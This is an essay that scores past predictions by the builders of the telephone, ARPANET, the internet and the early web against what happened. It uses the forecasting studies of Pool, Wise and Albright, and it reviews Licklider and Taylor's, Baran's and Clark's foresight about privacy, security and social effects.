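# How well did the builders of the internet, mobile phones and social media predict their social effects?

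## How predictions about technology are scored, and what the telephone showed

The internet, the mobile phone and social media are platform technologies, meaning that other people build services on them or communicate through them. Their inventors, investors and salespeople made many public predictions about how these technologies would affect society, and enough years have passed to compare most of those predictions with what happened. Researchers call this a retrospective technology assessment. Such assessments are useful now because companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) publish forecasts of how their own systems will change society, and the record of earlier technologies is one of the few things readers can check those forecasts against.

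A prediction counts for or against builders only if a builder made it. A builder is someone who designed, funded, ran or sold a technology. The telephone's builders included Alexander Graham Bell and Theodore Vail, who ran AT&T, the company that dominated American telephony. Critics, scholars and journalists are outsiders. Journalists and reformers predicted that the telephone would defeat crime, but the developers of the telephone system did not, so that failed prediction does not count against the builders.

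It also matters what a prediction is about. A use prediction is about what people will do with a technology, such as ordering dinner by telephone, while an effect prediction is about how society will change because people use it. The usual definition of technology forecasting leaves out effects. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* describes it as predicting the invention, timing, characteristics, performance or spread of a machine, material or technique. Effect predictions appear instead in speeches, advertisements and impact assessments. An impact assessment is a document in which a developer or an outsider sets out a product's expected effects on people and society, usually with planned safeguards.

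An attention economy is a market in which companies offer free services and earn money by selling users' time and attention to advertisers. Telephone subscribers paid for their service, so the telephone's history is a limited guide to later platforms.

### Pool's four types

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, published *Forecasting the Telephone* in 1983. He had gathered 186 predictions made over 65 years and sorted them by form. In *Forecasting the Internet*, Book and Frontani applied his method to internet predictions from 1993 to 1995 and described the four types he used.

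The first type is a plain prediction of how people will use the telephone. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) quotes one from the late 19th century by the novelist Edward Bellamy, who imagined people at home "in slippers and dressing gown", choosing among the day's entertainments in every city on earth.

The second type adds a consequence: people will use the telephone in manner x, and society will change in manner y. Elon University's collection of old telephone predictions includes an example from John J. Carty, AT&T's chief engineer. Carty expected a world telephone system to make a common language necessary and so to "join all the people of the earth into one brotherhood".

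The third type predicts that wide use of the telephone will change society in manner x, without specifying what people will use it for. One example is the belief, recorded by Pool, that the telephone would make people less lonely. The fourth type, "other propositions", covers everything else. It would include the inventor Elisha Gray's 1875 remark that Bell's "talking telegraph" had no commercial value at present.

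The difference between the second and third types affects what readers can learn when a prediction fails. Carty named a mechanism, so if the brotherhood does not arrive, a later reader can ask whether the network was never built or was built and did not have the expected result. A claim about loneliness that names no mechanism cannot be examined this way.

### The scoring rule

From here on, each prediction gets one of four marks. It is *right* if it came true, by the forecaster's date if there was one. It is *wrong* if it did not come true. It is *partly right* if only some of it came true, or if all of it came true late. It is *too vague to score* if reasonable people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether it came true. Where a forecaster gave no date, the test is how things stand in late 2026.

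The middle mark has a precedent. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) had ten senior US Army scientists judge 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020 on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). They used a scale because marking a partly correct forecast as a plain failure loses information. For example, a forecaster might predict that a device will do two things in 30 years, and it does only one because nobody wants the other any more. The scientists still chose 0 or 1 in most cases.

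Applied to the telephone, the rule gives results like these:

| Prediction | Type | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers hundreds of miles apart will see each other (the journalist Kate Field, 1878) | Use | Right | Video calls are common, though Field gave no date |
| People at home will choose among distant entertainments (Bellamy) | Use | Partly right | Radio and television did this on a large scale; the telephone did not |
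| A world telephone system will bring a common language and brotherhood (Carty) | Use plus social change | Partly right | The network exists, the rest does not |
| The telephone will defeat crime (journalists and reformers) | Social change | Wrong | Crime continued, and criminals got telephones too |
| The telephone will reduce loneliness (various) | Social change | Too vague to score | No measure, no date |
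| The telephone has no commercial value at present (Gray, 1875) | Other | Too vague to score | "At present" has no end date |

In addition to its mark, each miss gets a label that explains the error. A miss is either a prediction that failed or a large effect that builders left out of their predictions. It is *unforeseen* if nobody on record raised the possibility in time. It is *foreseen but dismissed* if someone raised it and the builders thought it unlikely or unimportant. It is *foreseen but overridden by business needs* if the builders took the warning seriously but went ahead for the sake of revenue, growth or competition. It is *known and not disclosed* if a company had evidence of the effect and kept it from the public.

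These labels need different kinds of proof. Old newspapers and books are enough to show that someone gave a warning. A historian needs some record of managers' reasons to show that business needs overrode the warning, and the company's own papers to show that it hid what it knew. Such papers often stay private for decades. "Unforeseen" is therefore always provisional, and a company that keeps its archive closed will look more innocent than one whose documents have leaked.

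### Traps in judging old forecasts

Hindsight is the most familiar problem. Pool warned that "Post-diction is almost as hard as prediction". In 1876 it was not obvious that the telephone's purpose was two-way conversation, though it seems so now. Bell impressed the judges at the Philadelphia centennial exhibition that June by transmitting Hamlet's soliloquy, and in the first transmission from Boston to New York an audience listened to an organ playing "Yankee Doodle". American Heritage recounts that in Hungary in 1893 the entrepreneur Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper, which gained more than 6,000 subscribers. They could hear news, stock prices and parliamentary reports by day and concerts or plays in the evening. Radio later made the idea obsolete, but without radio it was a sensible business with paying customers.

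Pool also showed why a sensible forecaster can expect to be wrong, using an example retold in Etheredge (1997), *What Next?*, a lecture on his legacy. Suppose that three outcomes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A good forecaster will name the third as the most likely but should also expect to be wrong, because the chance that one of the other two happens is 0.6. A single miss is therefore weak evidence about anyone's judgement, and a run of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence. If errors were independent and equally likely to be too hopeful or too gloomy, ten in a row would lean the same way about once in 500 tries. Builders read and repeat each other, so their errors are not independent, and real runs are weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

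Famous quotations are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because many are doubtful. President Rutherford Hayes supposedly called the telephone an amazing invention but asked who would ever want to use one. Elon University dates the remark to 1876, the year before Hayes became president, and Caslon Analytics' *forecasting*, a guide to failed predictions, lists it only as "attributed". Elon's collection also includes a scornful report in which a Western Union committee rejects Bell's patents, but warns that some people believe the account is apocryphal. In the best-known prediction about computers, Thomas Watson supposedly said there was a world market for five machines. IBM's explanation, relayed by Caslon Analytics, is that Thomas Watson Jr told shareholders in 1953 that the company had expected five orders for one model on a sales trip and had come home with 18.

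Quotations also become blunter as people repeat them. In 1878 William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, said that conditions in America "necessitate the use of such instruments more than here", because Britain had more than enough messengers and errand boys. On many lists of blunders, he says instead that the Americans need the telephone and "we do not". This version drops his reason and turns a comparison of demand in two countries into a flat denial, which is easier to laugh at.

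Even when every quotation is genuine, the choice of quotations can determine the answer. People predicted that the telephone would help criminals, help the police and bring people closer together, and they worried about its effect on privacy. With predictions this varied, a writer can find someone who foresaw almost any outcome. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, observed that those who believe in long-range forecasting tend to list the hits, while those who doubt it tend to list the failures. Luu, in a review of well-known futurists, found that the poor predictors would pick out a few old predictions that had come roughly true and use them to promote new ones.

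Vague wording and missing dates can also make predictions hard to score. In 1964 forecasters expected a central data store "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people, millions or billions. Kott and Perconti considered a 1992 report on military technology prescient but left it out because it had no time horizon to judge it against.

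A deadline makes a forecast far more useful. In 1912 the writer S. C. Gilfillan predicted "the home theatre of 1930", with moving pictures and sound cheap enough for every home. Television reached most American homes only in the 1950s. In a 2013 study summarised by Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and its target date. Gilfillan was looking 18 years ahead, which allows about five and a half years, so the home theatre had to arrive by 1935. His forecast fails that test, but it is partly right under the rule above, since the device came and the date was wrong.

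Old predictions nearly always lack a stated degree of confidence and a baseline for comparison. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is a good result if they claimed to be 50 percent sure but a poor one if they claimed 90 percent. A forecaster who makes only easy predictions will be right most of the time, so judging their skill requires a comparison with a simple method, such as extending the current trend. Muehlhauser looked for a large study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided such problems and did not find one. The scores given here have the same weakness and are best read as a rough record rather than a measurement.

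The last trap, peculiar to builders, is that their forecasts can change the outcome. Book and Frontani argue that published predictions set an agenda for inventors, who then make products to fit it. The AT&T chief engineer's statement that "we will build up a world telephone system" is partly a forecast and partly a plan by someone in a position to carry it out. Builders' statements can also serve their interests as buyers. According to Elon University, Bell System employees at one point deliberately disparaged the American telephone system to depress the share prices of all telephone companies, so that Bell could buy smaller competitors more easily. A good warning, by contrast, may persuade people to act and then look mistaken because the harm never came.

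Builders therefore have an advantage in predicting how a network will develop and be used, because they can build it and, to some extent, steer what people do on it. They don't have that advantage in predicting its effects on friendship, crime or politics, which they control much less.

### Who forecast the telephone well

Pool found it hard to say what set the good telephone forecasters apart. In Book and Frontani's account, the clearest answer was that the best predictions came from people who considered the technology and the market together. But Pool saw little market analysis in the 186 predictions he studied. Most were about whether the telephone would be available, what people might use it for, its side effects, how it would combine with other technologies and whether it could serve social goals.

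The best-known misjudgements fit this account. Gray understood the technology as well as anyone alive, and came within hours of beating Bell to the Patent Office, but saw no business in it. William Orton, the president of Western Union, had an equally good knowledge of the communications market, but his knowledge was of telegrams. His company had more than 7,000 telegraph offices and carried nearly 20 million messages in 1876, the year he turned down an offer to buy Bell's patents for $100,000. These anecdotes are hand-picked, so they have the weakness just described, and they illustrate Pool's finding without proving it.

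Builders with both skills did not foresee everything. The sociologist Claude Fischer (1990) studied the American telephone industry's advertising and found that promoters had decided people would use the telephone for short, practical messages because it descended from the telegraph. They did not intend it for gossip. Customers wanted to talk to their friends and relatives, and did so despite resistance from the companies and their sales agents. Fischer credits consumers alone with making the telephone sociable.

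LIRNEasia's *ICTs and loneliness* (2012), a commentary on the think tank's website, gives a similar account of the car. In this account, Americans, and especially women, turned both the telephone and the car into "technologies of sociability", although companies had marketed them for other purposes. Fischer developed the argument at length in *America Calling*, a social history of the telephone to 1940 that starts from the private customer rather than the machine or the company. According to a review in a journal of technical education, the book's main theme is that consumers ultimately decide which uses of a technology will predominate.

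Telephone companies had years to watch how customers used the telephone, because it spread slowly. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston series, one American in a thousand had a telephone in 1880, and only about one in seventy had one by the late 1890s. The companies resisted chatting, so they must have noticed it. Under the rule above, this miss counts as foreseen but dismissed. Managers considered chatting a misuse of a serious instrument, but it was a large part of what people wanted to pay for.

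Fischer's history shows that builders can get even use predictions wrong, though these ought to be the easier kind for them. The telephone companies undersold the social value of their product, even though technology companies might be expected to exaggerate how much their products will bring people together. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, makes the wider point that forecasts are mostly too optimistic, but that the success of some technologies has surprised even their inventors and promoters.

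### Wise's count of American forecasts

The telephone is a single case. The best early source for a base rate, meaning how often predictions of a given kind have come true, is *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976). The historian George Wise collected predictions that Americans made in those 50 years about technical changes and their effects, and compared them with what happened. His sample contained 1,556 published predictions, according to *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980).

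Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a section of a textbook on technology forecasting, breaks the results down into 18 technological areas. In the median area 45 percent of the predictions were right, and the middle half of the areas lay between 38 and 51 percent. Housing came last with 18 percent (4 of 22) and new materials first with 78 percent (14 of 18), but both figures rest on few cases. The textbook calls the overall result "much better than chance", which is hard to accept as it stands because nobody knows what share of open-ended predictions would come true by chance.

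The most important result for social effects is that, within the sample, predictions of the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change. This is unsurprising, because an effect prediction can come true for the reasons its author gave only if the technology arrives, people use it as expected, and society responds to that use as expected. If each step has a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent.

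Such chains can fail at a single step. In 1946 the sociologist William Ogburn predicted that aircraft would slightly reduce the number of births. According to a later sociologist quoted by Caslon Analytics, families had put off having children to pay for a car, so Ogburn supposed that they would do the same to pay for a plane. It was not absurd to think that saving for a plane would delay children, but he was wrong that families would buy planes, so the conclusion he drew about births was wrong too.

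Later work suggests that forecasts about computers and communications are most reliable when they predict the technology itself. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000. About 80 percent of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to computing power already rising and its cost falling in 1967, and to both trends continuing. If the same holds for later technologies, a failure to foresee what the machines could do cannot explain their builders' mistakes about society.

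Wise also asked whether experts did better. General technical expertise had at best a weak relation to accuracy, and expertise in the specific field had none. Armstrong, however, reports that in the same study people with experience in the relevant field seemed to do slightly better than outsiders. Any advantage was small, which agrees with the other research Armstrong reviewed, on subjects from share prices to psychiatric patients, in which a little knowledge improved predictions of change and more knowledge added almost nothing.

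Luu reached a different conclusion about futurists, finding that those with relatively accurate records had a deep understanding of their subject. They also tended to have learned from their past errors. This may be what separates them from the ordinary experts in Wise's sample, since people can work in a field without checking their past predictions.

Armstrong advised people who buy forecasts to use several independent experts who were "not actually involved in the situation". A builder who predicts the effects of their own product is involved by definition.

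## What the designers of computer networks expected, 1960 to 1989

J.C.R. Licklider had run the computing office of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funded research for the US Defense Department, and Robert Taylor was running it in 1968. The agency was then planning to link 14 computers in a network, the ARPANET, which later grew into the internet. In *The Computer as a Communication Device*, Licklider and Taylor (1968) predicted what such networks would cost, how people would use them and how they would affect society.

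In "The Computer as a Communication Device" (1968), J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor predicted that "in a few years" people would communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face. They argued that people come to a project meeting with different mental models of the work, and communicate only when they compare those models and bring them closer together. The telephone is poor at this because callers cannot point at a shared diagram or change it. Licklider and Taylor expected a shared computer display to do better.

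Licklider and Taylor's main evidence was a two-day progress review organised by Doug Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute. Participants sat at a square of tables around six monitors. Anyone could move a pointer with a mouse, and speakers could call up the files behind their outlines. Licklider and Taylor judged that the group did in two days what might normally have taken a week. They had no second group for comparison, and because everyone was in the same room, the meeting could not show how well the method would work at a distance.

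### The cost forecast

The cost estimate had a much firmer basis. The two men allowed, per user per hour, $1 for a console (a terminal with a keyboard and a printer or screen), $5 for a share of a processor, 70 cents for storage, $3 for a leased line and $1 for software. The total of $10.70 assumes 160 hours of use a month for the console and the user's personal files, which they thought unrealistic. At a quarter of that use, the hourly cost of the console and storage rises from $1.70 to $6.80, and the total becomes $15.80, or about $16.

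They compared this with a day trip from Boston to Washington. Air and taxi fares came to $64, and four hours of travel at $16 an hour added another $64. The trip therefore cost $128 for eight working hours in Washington, which is also $16 an hour.

Sixteen dollars still sounded expensive, but nobody could buy the system yet, and the cost of a unit of processing or storage had fallen by half or more every two years for two decades. Three more halvings over six years would reduce the $5 for processing to 62.5 cents.

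Licklider and Taylor also noted that transmission was getting cheaper much more slowly than processing and storage, and they expected it to be the largest cost within six years. On their first set of figures, if only processing and storage became cheaper, the $3 for transmission would make up just over half of an hourly bill of about $5.70. Baran's *Communication Policy Issues for the Coming Computer Utility* reported in 1968 that communications already made up more than half the cost of some planned systems. Telephone companies rented out a whole channel for at least a minute at a time, while a person at a console sends short, occasional bursts. As a remedy, Licklider and Taylor proposed a network of small computers that would combine many users' bursts on the same lines, as the ARPANET later did.

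### The predictions about people

The social predictions had no comparable data behind them. The table scores the main ones.

| Prediction | Type | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities will form around common interests instead of location | Use | Right | Online groups exist for almost every interest |
| People will link files instead of sending letters or telegrams | Use | Partly right | Email and shared files replaced most of both, but people still post letters |
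| People will seldom make telephone calls | Use | Partly right | Messages and video replaced many calls, but calling is still common |
| People will spend more time in teleconferences and seldom travel purely for business | Use | Partly right | Teleconferences are routine, but business travel is still a large industry |
| A program will know your friends, purchases and values, and act for you | Use | Partly right | The records exist, but companies control most of them |
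| Online individuals will be happier | Use plus social change | Too vague to score | No measure and no comparison group |
| If access is a privilege, the network may widen gaps in intellectual opportunity | Social change | Partly right | Access is still unequal, but its effect on the gaps is hard to isolate |
| Unemployment will disappear forever | Use plus social change | Wrong | Every country still has unemployment |

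Licklider and Taylor described a program called OLIVER, named after the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge. At its owner's command, it would note what the owner read and bought. It would also distinguish the owner's friends from mere acquaintances. Companies now keep similar records on billions of people and use them to decide which posts and advertisements each person sees. Licklider and Taylor foresaw such records but expected them to be used for the benefit of the person they described. They wanted each user to have complete control over personal files and to hand out the "keys" to them.

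They argued that people would be happier online because they would choose whom to talk to more by common interests and goals and less by "accidents of proximity". People did gain that choice, but later studies of internet users have produced conflicting results on whether it made them happier.

The two men's warning about access depended on whether being online would be a privilege or a right, a question they left open. For decades it was a privilege of richer people and countries, and about two billion people are still offline. Their forecast about unemployment deserves less weight. It depended on the network transforming education, and they wrote, apparently as a joke, that the jobs would come from the whole population of the world joining in an "infinite crescendo of on-line interactive debugging".

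The two kinds of forecast differed in quality because the forecasters had measurements for only one of them. They had twenty years of prices for processing and storage. For the social effects they had Engelbart's meeting and the experience of about a thousand people in roughly half a dozen computing communities. Many of those people were computer scientists or creative specialists who had already seen a use for the machines, so they were a poor guide to how everyone else would behave. Licklider and Taylor admitted that some of their colleagues were confident "to the point of religious zeal". Nobody had figures showing how friendship or happiness changed as people spent more time online, so the forecasters had no trend to extend.

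### How well others forecast the technology

The best-known forecasts of the time came from outsiders. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a policy research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright reviewed these forecasts in 2002.

According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5. The labels were "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that came true), "Okay" (a good prediction that came true), "Not Yet", "Oops" (just wrong) and "What?" (the judges wondered what the forecasters had been thinking). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

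About 45 percent of all the forecasts passed. In computing and communication, 80 percent passed, well above the rate in any of Albright's other eight fields, which ranged from aerospace to lifestyle. The four best-rated forecasts included cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses and the widespread use of computers in business. The four worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining.

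The averaging is open to criticism. If seven judges chose "Okay" and one chose "Not Yet", the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail, even though almost the whole panel thought it had come true. Muehlhauser notes that averaging ranks like these is technically improper but guesses that it made little difference to the result. A simpler test by the futurist Andy Hines supports him. Hines went through the same 100 forecasts and found that 49 percent had clearly come true by 2000, with another 25 percent close. He already knew Albright's result, so his check was not blind.

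Muehlhauser thought Albright's method reasonable enough that rating the forecasts again would add little. But he pointed out that nobody had asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were, so it is impossible to tell whether a score of 45 percent was impressive. Some forecasts were also ambiguous, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", and the judges disagreed most about those.

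The score looks poor compared with the forecasters' own confidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates that these innovations were very likely. They might not have meant that 90 percent would come true, but they must have thought these innovations likelier than those on a second, "less likely" list, which they gave chances of between one in six and five in six. Muehlhauser therefore concluded that they were hugely overconfident.

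Paul Baran, an engineer who co-invented packet switching (the method of sending data in small blocks that the internet uses), foresaw two-way home services but misjudged when people would want them. He surveyed the likely market for these services in 1970. His *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (1975) covered 30 of them and predicted that the industry would start in 1980 and grow to $20 billion in annual sales. A 1971 report by Baran and his colleagues at the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation he had co-founded, described such services in detail. Boing Boing's *Prophecies of the Internet, 1971* (2011) quotes its descriptions of a newspaper arranged to suit each reader, a library of films to watch on demand, and restaurant menus and reservations on a screen.

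All of these now exist, so the predictions were right about what people would do, but the market developed late. Videotex, for example, was an early service that delivered pages of information to a home screen. In the early 1980s, several companies forecast how many American households would have it by 1990, and their figures ranged from 4 million to 25 million, according to *The Market for New Residential Services*. About one million households subscribed to a commercial service in December 1990.

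A reader commenting on Boing Boing pointed out that the users in Baran's list of home services only consume information and never publish any. Licklider and Taylor were more accurate, since they expected people to be active participants who would add to what they found.

Participation is the subject of *The Network Nation* (1978), by the sociologist Starr Roxanne Hiltz and Murray Turoff, a computer scientist who had designed conferencing systems. In computer conferencing, members of a group read and answer each other's messages on a shared system whenever it suits them. Hiltz and Turoff expected it to be as widely used by the mid-1990s as the telephone was when they wrote. Only a small minority of people were online by then, but group messaging later became about as common as telephoning. Like the videotex companies, Hiltz and Turoff were right about the service but expected it too early.

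### Baran on society

Baran also thought harder about harm than the other builders did. In his 1969 paper *On the Impact of the New Communications Media upon Social Values*, he assumed that the technology would arrive and asked what effects it would have. He wrote only briefly about the portable telephone itself before turning to the trouble it would cause by ringing "at just the wrong time, and with a wrong number".

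Baran's most striking concern was that television might divide the country politically. He noticed that nearly every ideological group already had its own newspaper, and imagined enough television channels to keep each group fully occupied. Groups might then hold "distinctly differing models of reality, without overlap", and lose the shared experience that a nation needs. Licklider and Taylor had also expected people to spend their time with others who shared their interests, but they thought this would make individuals happier. Baran was partly right. Groups with their own media and their own version of events are now familiar, but most people still come across some of the same news.

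Baran also expected computers to take over much clerical work and some of middle management, but he thought jobs would shift and did not predict mass unemployment. His forecast has held up better than the prediction that unemployment would end, although he was wrong to think that pharmacists might become obsolete. He repeated a claim, popular among programmers, that the richest man in the world in 2000 would be a programmer. Bill Gates, who wrote software before he ran Microsoft, topped the Forbes list of the world's richest people that year.

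He was wrong about cities. He expected communication to replace so much travel that tall office buildings would be unnecessary and dense cities might become as uneconomic as small farms. More than half of the world's population now lives in urban areas. His argument failed at one step, as Ogburn's forecast about aircraft and births did. People gained the ability to work together at a distance, but most still wanted to live near other people and jobs.

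Baran's predictions are harder to score than these examples suggest, because he phrased many of his concerns as questions, which cannot turn out to be false, and gave almost no dates. He also wrote about television and computers together, so some of his correct predictions describe things already happening in 1969. Even so, his work shows that a network builder could see serious social risks before the ARPANET carried its first message.

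### Privacy

Baran's warnings about privacy were more specific. In July 1966 a committee of the US House of Representatives held hearings on a proposed National Data Center, which would have combined statistical data from federal agencies. Baran testified that linking many remote-access computers could endanger "the individual's right to privacy", as quoted in *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022).

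Baran also recommended safeguards to the committee. *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020), a post on a blog about the history of information security, reproduces his list. He wanted operators to encrypt sensitive data on communication lines and in storage, and outside auditors to check programs at random for any "secret door" left by a programmer. He also wanted the system to record who asked for information and alert a human operator if one source made an unusual number of requests. The blog's author considers this advice in line with modern practice. Baran wanted the computer industry to build in such safeguards before the government had to force it to.

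Congressman Frank Horton asked whether a law could require a computer that released only statistics, never an individual's record. Baran replied that safeguards could make misuse difficult, but would not promise they would be foolproof. He explained that operators have to keep the raw data because nobody knows in advance every question they will want to ask.

Baran (1967), in *Remarks on the Question of Privacy*, correctly predicted that organisations would connect their systems to save money and improve performance, and that the safeguards would at first be too weak for such sensitive information. Baran (1968), in *On the Engineer's Responsibility in Protecting Privacy*, explained that safeguards are expensive and engineers learn to complete the task they are given as cheaply as possible. He wanted engineering schools to teach students about the behaviour of people and organisations.

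Another of his papers from this period, *On the Future Computer Era*, describes lenders and insurers using computerised records to screen out the riskiest customers. Screening would make sense for each firm, but if every firm did it, many people would be unable to get insurance or a job. Credit scoring and automated screening of job applicants have made this a familiar complaint, though the number of people they have shut out is disputed.

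Much of the alarm at the hearings on the National Data Center was about "Big Brother", meaning the state. The plan for the center failed. According to *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, private companies then became the main holders of Americans' personal data.

A builder therefore foresaw the loss of privacy, and the public record fits the label "foreseen but dismissed". Baran's remark about cost suggests that business needs sometimes overrode the warning, but he was commenting on engineers in general, not documenting any company's decision.

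### Security and the internet's design goals

Willis Ware also warned early about deliberate attacks on networks. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, Ware (1967) told a large computer conference that networks were open to eavesdropping, wiretapping and the theft of files, and asked whether a foreign intelligence service might take an interest in one. He worked at the RAND Corporation, the research organisation where Baran had developed packet switching.

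David Clark of MIT, who helped to design the internet's protocols (the rules by which computers exchange data), later explained what the designers had been trying to achieve. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, names one fundamental goal, which was to connect existing networks so that people could use them together. He then gives seven further goals in order of importance:

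1. Communication must continue when networks or gateways (the machines that join them) fail.
2. The internet must support several types of communication service.
3. It must work with many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations must be able to manage their own parts.
5. It must be cost effective.
6. Attaching a new computer must take little effort.
7. It must be possible to account for the resources people use.

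The list does not include protection against abuse. Its order reflects the project's military origins. Planners of a military network expect an enemy to destroy equipment, so survival came first, while accounting mattered little in wartime. Clark pointed out that designers of a commercial network would have put accounting much nearer the top.

The first goal also made the internet easier to abuse. The designers wanted a conversation to survive the loss of a gateway, so they kept the essential information about the conversation in the computers at each end. Gateways passed on each block of data without keeping a record of the conversation, so any other gateway could take over. But this meant the network had to rely on the attached computers to behave properly. That was reasonable when those computers belonged to a few universities, laboratories and military sites whose staff often knew one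 another.

The designers had access to security expertise. Clark recalled, in an interview described in *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI* (Woods, 2026), that they were "just twelve dudes in a room" and that the National Security Agency, which protects and intercepts communications for the US government, was represented there. One interviewee in Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019) remembers that many people worked on security but nobody applied their results to the civilian internet. The historian Janet Abbate offered Xconomy the cultural explanation that the internet's designers valued openness partly in reaction to AT&T, which controlled its telephone network centrally and did not let customers attach their own equipment.

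In November 1988, a few months after Clark's paper appeared, the first worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) to spread widely across the internet struck. Clark was chairing a meeting of network engineers when the news arrived, and HSToday's *A Flaw In the Design* describes this as the moment he grasped the internet's dark side.

*The Making of a Vulnerable Internet* (Internet Hall of Fame, 2015) records that The Washington Post asked several of the designers about this in 2015. Vint Cerf, who designed the core protocols with Robert Kahn, told the newspaper, "We didn't focus on how you could wreck this system intentionally." He and his colleagues had thought about intruders and military threats, but had not expected the internet's own users to attack one another. Baran's 1966 advice about secret doors and suspicious requests had been directed at such people, who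 misuse legitimate access. He was mainly worried about stolen information, which is a different kind of harm from a worm disabling computers. Still, the general danger was known and the designers left it out of their goals, so this miss was also foreseen but dismissed.

A design that relies on users' good behaviour is much riskier with a billion strangers than with a few thousand colleagues. Leonard Kleinrock, whose laboratory at UCLA hosted the first ARPANET computer, could never have foreseen one billion users, according to a 2015 Internet Hall of Fame headline summarising his view.

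Clark has since described another omission, a built-in way to handle payments. He told The Swarthmore Phoenix (*David Clark '66 on the Internet*, 2010) that economists had complained to the designers in the 1990s that "you really screwed this up" by leaving it out. In Woods's version, an economist told him in 1995 that he had botched the protocols for routing money. Clark answered that he had not designed any, and the economist said that was the point. The closest goal on the 1988 list was accounting for resources, which came last. Clark now thinks that large companies such as Facebook solved the problem for themselves and made their fortunes from the solution. He says the designers also never settled how people should prove who they are online, which makes impersonation easy.

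Clark had expected hackers and cyberterrorism. He told Woods that he and his colleagues had not appreciated "the potential for manipulation by people with a lot of market power" until large centralised services appeared. In MIT CSAIL Alliances' *AI and the Internet with MIT CSAIL Senior Research Scientist David Clark*, he adds that manipulators exploit people's need to belong and can draw them into scams and extremist groups. Licklider and Taylor had counted on this need when they predicted that online communities would make people happier.

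## What the web's promoters promised, 1990 to 1997

Tim Berners-Lee, a software engineer at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, wrote the first version of the World Wide Web in 1990. It let people move between documents on different computers by following links. In 1993 a team at the University of Illinois that included the student Marc Andreessen released Mosaic, a browser that could show pictures and was much easier to use than earlier browsers. Until then, most predictions about computer networks had appeared in technical papers and at hearings. Now editors at newspapers and at a new magazine, Wired, wanted them too.

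### Two collections of predictions

Book and Frontani gathered 244 of these predictions, mainly from The New York Times and Wired. They searched a newspaper database for "Internet" together with words such as "predict" and "forecast". They also searched for "information superhighway", because many writers in 1993 did not yet say "internet". For each prediction they recorded who made it, its subject and which of Pool's four types it belonged to.

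They sorted the results into nine themes, including the economy, schools, privacy and a smaller world. Forecasters mentioned online shopping more often than any other activity. The internet predictions focused slightly more on how people would use the technology, and slightly less on how society would change, than Pool's telephone predictions did, but the difference was not significant.

Book and Frontani chose not to grade the predictions, because most were worded too vaguely to measure. For example, Nicholas Negroponte, who ran the MIT Media Lab, predicted that software agents would assemble a personal newspaper for each reader. Some people had used agents this way by 2002, but Negroponte had not said how many would have to do so for the prediction to count as correct. Book and Frontani still conclude that the successes "far outweigh" what the forecasters missed, but they have no count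 to support that overall judgment.

The collection also includes several statements from 1990 to 1992, although the study covers 1993 to 1995, and its appendix lists some statements twice. The researchers considered sorting the forecasters into academics, industry experts, engineers and journalists, but gave up because so many people fitted more than one group. Their results therefore cannot show whether builders predicted better than outsiders.

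A larger collection, the *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, followed in 2003. Janna Anderson of Elon University and 65 undergraduates searched more than 40 books, found predictions in nearly 500 publications, and compiled more than 4,200 statements by about 1,000 people. The Pew Internet & American Life Project had suggested repeating Pool's work for the internet, and the results led it to survey experts about the future from 2004 on, according to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*. The team did not grade the predictions either, because in 2003 it was too early to judge most of them.

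Both collections favour people the press liked to quote. Anderson's team spent a month choosing 200 "Internet personalities" and then searched for their names. Elon University acknowledges that Negroponte and Bill Gates, the head of Microsoft, are slightly over-represented because they wrote whole books of predictions. Reporters and editors had also shortened many of the quotations before the students found them. Wired often hired experts to write about other experts, or about themselves. Engineers who privately expected modest changes had little chance of getting into either collection, so both probably make the typical builder's predictions look bolder than they were.

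### Counting users

Forecasts of user numbers are the easiest to check. In 1992 Vint Cerf told The Boston Globe that the United States would have 100 million users by the end of the decade, with tens of millions more abroad. In 1995 he predicted at least 300 million worldwide by 2000, according to Elon University.

He was right about both totals. Estimates cited by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications put the number of users at 106 million in the United States in July 1999 and about 276 million worldwide in February 2000. NECTEC, a Thai research centre, gives 361 million for 2000. His only mistake was to underestimate the number of users outside the United States, which was well over 100 million.

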